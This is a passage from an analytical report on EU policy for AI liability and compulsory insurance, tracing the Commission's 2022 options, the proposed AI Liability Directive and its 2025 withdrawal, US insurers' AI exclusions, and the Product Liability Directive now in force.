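The first step is also doubtful because it equates AI's share of the economy with its share of liability premiums, which assumes that a euro spent on AI carries the same risk as a euro spent on anything else. The software in a delivery robot may cost little compared with the harm the robot can do. The multiplier of five is a judgement too, since the Commission expected the AI market to grow six to ten times by 2025 but assumed that better data would offset part of the effect. It published the figures in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

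Across the whole EU, the extra premiums from compulsory cover would pay for about two to five accidents at the 2020 draft's cap of EUR 2 million. This may be realistic for a small number of new machines, but it leaves little room for a year with unusually high claims. The figures also don't show what an individual company would pay. A cleaning company that had never bought liability insurance, for example, would have to pay for a whole policy rather than ten percent more for an existing one.

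The estimate suggests that the Commission expected the duty to be cheap for the economy as a whole. It does not show what Parliament's version would have cost, because the 2020 draft covered private operators as well as professionals and required backend operators to have insurance.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The Commission wrote that a competitive market for AI liability insurance "may safely be expected" and would offer effective cover at moderate prices. It pointed to early products such as a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that lets AI providers guarantee the performance of their systems. Insurance Europe had also told the Commission that general liability policies usually covered material damage caused by AI, so many companies already had cover because their policies did not exclude it.

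Insurers in the United States have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. The exclusions are optional, but the law firm Jones Day expects wide adoption because insurers rely so heavily on ISO's forms (*AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions*, 2026). Berkley, an American insurer, has introduced its own AI exclusion, which it calls "absolute".

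ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This clearly covers a chatbot. It may also cover a delivery robot, because an insurer could argue that the robot's trained model produces a response whenever it makes the robot turn.

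Some insurers have also begun to cover AI expressly. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (April 2026) reported the first such policies and quoted a broker who said that only "a few carriers" had started to adopt the ISO exclusions. According to the law firm Fenwick's *End Silent AI Emerging AI Exclusions Coverage Fragmentation and Practical Implications*, however, exclusions are the more common response. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were filing for permission to use exclusions, but that it was too early to know how many customers would be affected at renewal.

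This evidence is American, and European insurers may act differently. It makes the word "safely" in the Commission's forecast look too strong, though it does not refute the forecast. It also supports both sides of the argument about compulsion. Under a voluntary system, the delivery company could lose its AI cover at the next renewal, and the pedestrian would find out only after the accident. A compulsory policy with a minimum scope set by law would prevent this. But the insurer could then decline to sell the policy, and the company would be unable to use its robots unless the law also accepted a bank guarantee or pool membership.

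## What did the Commission do with the idea, and what is left of it?

In response to Parliament's second request, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, but did not include a duty to insure. The accompanying impact assessment compared three options for helping people harmed by AI. Only the second included compulsory insurance, and the Commission chose the third.

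### Three options

Option 1 would have made fault easier to prove. A court could order a company to hand over records that the AI Act required it to keep. If the victim showed that the company had broken one of the act's safety rules, the court would presume that the breach had caused the harm. The victim would not have to explain what had happened inside the AI, but would still have to show that somebody was at fault.

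Option 2 added strict liability for businesses that operate certain highly autonomous systems. As in Parliament's draft, an annex would list the systems. The European Commission suggested criteria for the list, such as how often or how badly a system could harm life, health or property, and whether it put the general public at risk. Drones and self-driving vehicles might qualify, but probably not a stationary robot in a closed workplace. The option could also include a duty to insure. The victim could then claim directly from the insurer, which could recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

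Option 2 was in some ways better than Parliament's 2020 draft, which gave victims no direct claim against the insurer. Option 2 also placed strict liability only on the business in control of the operation, so a delivery robot would probably have needed one policy instead of two.

Option 3 consisted of the rules in option 1 and a later review of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed as well.

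| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier proof of fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability | No | For business operators of listed systems | Decision after a review |
| Duty to insure | No | Possible, with a direct claim against the insurer | Decision after a review |
| Commission's score (maximum 30) | 24 | 21 | 24 |

### Why the Commission chose to wait

The Commission's first reason was that nobody could yet define the risky systems precisely enough. It called a duty to insure a "market entry requirement" because a company without the required policy may not operate, so companies need to know for certain whether it applies to them. Most of the relevant systems were not yet on the market, and the Commission did not know what features they would have or who would control them.

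Parliament had run into the same problem when it left its annex blank. The Commission considered drones and self-driving vehicles likely candidates for compulsory insurance. A short list limited to them might have solved the problem, but it would have added little because EU law already required insurance for motor vehicles and for drones above 20 kg. Compulsory insurance would have mattered more for machines like delivery robots, which the Commission mentioned as an example of AI that challenges existing liability rules.

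The second reason was that the need for strict liability was unproven, because making it easier for victims to prove their claims might be enough. The Commission estimated that option 1 would save a victim about EUR 2,000 in legal costs per case, and option 2 about EUR 2,500. This small difference may understate the extra benefit of option 2, because the estimate leaves out people who would never have sued under the existing rules, and they may gain the most from strict liability.

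This is a fair argument for postponing strict liability, but a weaker one for postponing insurance. Easier proof helps the pedestrian win her case, but she still gets nothing if the delivery company is bankrupt. The Commission acknowledged that compulsory insurance would protect victims from this risk, but considered it only as an addition to strict liability, not to fault-based liability.

Waiting would also give insurers time to collect the claims data they said they lacked. The Commission acknowledged that waiting would leave any gap in protection open until the review.

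The scores in the table come from six criteria, each worth up to five points. Option 2 lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence with other laws and proportionality. The scores are judgements, and a three-point gap is weak evidence that option 2 was worse. Options 1 and 3 tied because they would have introduced the same rules at first. The Commission chose option 3 partly because it reflected more of Parliament's request and of what the public had said.

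### What citizens and businesses wanted

The Commission's public consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022 and drew 233 responses. It asked about strict liability with full harmonisation, where every member state would have the same rules, and with minimum harmonisation, where states could keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims.

Of 88 citizens, 68 (77 percent) favoured full harmonisation. The seven consumer organisations supported only minimum harmonisation, presumably because it would not weaken stricter national laws. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions also wanted compulsory insurance to accompany strict liability.

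Businesses were less opposed to strict liability than the Commission's summary suggests. The "clear majority" that the Commission reported against it existed for minimum harmonisation, which 59 of 84 businesses (70 percent) opposed and 12 supported. Full harmonisation was opposed by 35 (42 percent) and supported by 28 (33 percent). Some companies evidently objected less to strict liability than to having different versions of it across the EU. Nearly all of the nine small and medium-sized companies that answered individually were in favour.

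The respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure opinion among Europeans or European companies as a whole. The Commission had good reason to give more weight to the 70 percent, since all three of its options used minimum harmonisation. It considered full harmonisation politically unrealistic because national liability laws differ so much.

### The directive and its review clause

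The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) set out option 3 in nine articles. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. The victim would first have to ask the provider or user for it and present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court would have to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

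Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output.
- The output had caused the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the accident. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link.

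Suppose the robot's instructions prohibit its use on crowded pavements after dark, and the delivery company ignores them. The pedestrian would have to prove the breach and show that the robot's turn injured her, but she would not have to show how darkness led the software to make that turn. Article 4 would not have helped her in the case that had worried members of Parliament in 2017, where the company followed every instruction and the robot had learned to cut corners.

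Article 5 was all that remained of compulsory insurance. It required the Commission to report on whether strict liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and on "the need for insurance coverage". A recital specified that the review should consider "mandatory insurance", as Parliament had suggested. The Commission would add a legislative proposal only "where appropriate".

The report was due seven years after the directive's entry into force, which was five years after the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the directive on the day the Commission proposed it, the report would not have been due until 2029.

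More realistically, the directive would have entered into force at the end of 2026, and the Commission's report would have been due by the end of 2033. If the Commission had then immediately proposed compulsory insurance, lawmakers had taken two years to adopt the proposal, and national governments had taken another two to implement it, operators would have had to buy insurance from the end of 2037. The Commission could have reported earlier, but the directive would not have required it to.

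### How the proposal ended

Work on the directive stopped while Parliament and the Council finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated an updated *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which matched the act's final wording and left the review clause unchanged.

Axel Voss was again the rapporteur. His committee, Legal Affairs, asked Parliament's research service for a further study, which appeared on 19 September 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the file, the study recommended a broader law that would cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and would combine fault-based and strict liability. It also recommended a regulation rather than a directive, so that the same rules would apply in every EU country.

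Many members wanted less legislation. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted the opinion of the Internal Market Committee, rejected the text and wanted to see the effects of the new product liability rules first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", as reported in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

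On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider another proposal or a different approach. Voss told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had "caved", probably because of pressure from industry lobbyists.

A week later, the political groups' coordinators on the Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on the file (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). But on 20 May the committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection too. Voss had planned to present his own report in June, with a vote of the full Parliament in February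 2026.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, as recorded in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Parliament could still have challenged the decision in court, but on 3 December its Legal Affairs Committee rejected doing so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

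### Why the Commission gave up

The official explanation is plausible because agreement was not close, but governments had barely tried to reach one. The Commission had written in 2022 that member states were reluctant to harmonise private law, and in more than two years governments had held only preliminary discussions in the Council. However, the talks had been on hold for much of that time, and governments had sent written comments only in October 2024. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue.

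Opponents in Parliament relied more on the proposal's overlap with the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU had just adopted and which covers software. The overlap is only partial, because product liability mainly concerns producers, while the AI Liability Directive would also have helped people with claims against users of AI, such as an employer whose recruitment software discriminates. The overlap helps explain why few members defended the proposal, but not why the Commission changed its mind, since the Commission had designed the two laws as a package.

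The Commission's turn towards deregulation fits the timing better. Its 2025 work programme promised to simplify EU rules, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told an AI summit in Paris that "we have to cut red tape". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, instead said that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways" (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This is a reasonable criticism of a directive based on minimum harmonisation, but it is at least as good an argument for the regulation that Parliament's researchers had recommended as for having no law.

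Some MEPs suspected American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules at the Paris summit the week the Commission announced the withdrawal. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, pointed out that Vance and von der Leyen had met there. He asked for the Commission's documents on the decision and sued for access when he did not get them.

The timing is only weak evidence that US opposition led to the withdrawal. The withdrawal notice lists about thirty proposals, some more than ten years old, on subjects from fishing to taxes. The Commission probably didn't compile such a list in response to a meeting that week, though it could have added this proposal late or anticipated American objections. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone thinks US opposition may have played a part but that the proposal's prospects were already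 poor.

The directive probably stalled because it had too few supporters. The Commission wanted fewer rules, which is probably why it dropped the directive a year before Parliament planned to vote. Pressure from Washington or technology companies may have contributed, but the public evidence does not establish how much.

### What applies now

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date. It treats software as a product, so a company that supplies the software for a delivery robot can be liable for defects in it. A manufacturer that controls a robot's updates can no longer escape liability for a software defect just because it appeared after the robot left the factory.

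This helps the pedestrian, but she must still prove a defect, except in some cases where courts can presume one. The directive covers the injury to her wrist and the damage to her bicycle. Frattone notes that it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used commercially, and that producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

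The directive does not require producers to have insurance, but Article 8 contains a weak version of the compensation fund that Parliament asked for in 2017. If nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. A country can therefore comply with the directive without having a fund.

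Insurance is compulsory only for particular kinds of machine, whether or not they use AI. A self-driving car needs motor insurance like any other car, and a drone above 20 kg needs cover whether a person or software flies it. The EU's motor insurance directive covers vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace is therefore outside the directive, and a company can operate one without insurance unless national law goes further.

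### Calls to bring the rules back

In July 2025, the month the Commission approved the withdrawal, Parliament published the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini's study recommending strict liability for high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy, providers or deployers would be liable, depending on how involved each was. They would compensate victims first, then recover the money from others, for example by suing a manufacturer under product liability law.

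Bertolini argued that professional companies are better placed than individual victims to investigate accidents and pursue whoever caused them. He considered special rules on disclosing evidence unnecessary under strict liability. In 2022 the Commission took the opposite approach, which was to make fault easier to prove and leave strict liability for later. Strict liability alone would not protect victims from a deployer that has no money.

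The debate returned in the autumn of 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, caused problems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that some happened during testing, before the systems were on sale. Product liability may not help in such cases because it generally applies to products already on the market or in use. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had worked on the AI Liability Directive, discussed the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal and the case for a new European approach.

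*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that members formally asked the Commission about reviving the directive, but it defended the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a dispute in Parliament among the groups that usually support the Commission president. A Green member rejected the idea that liability rules hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."
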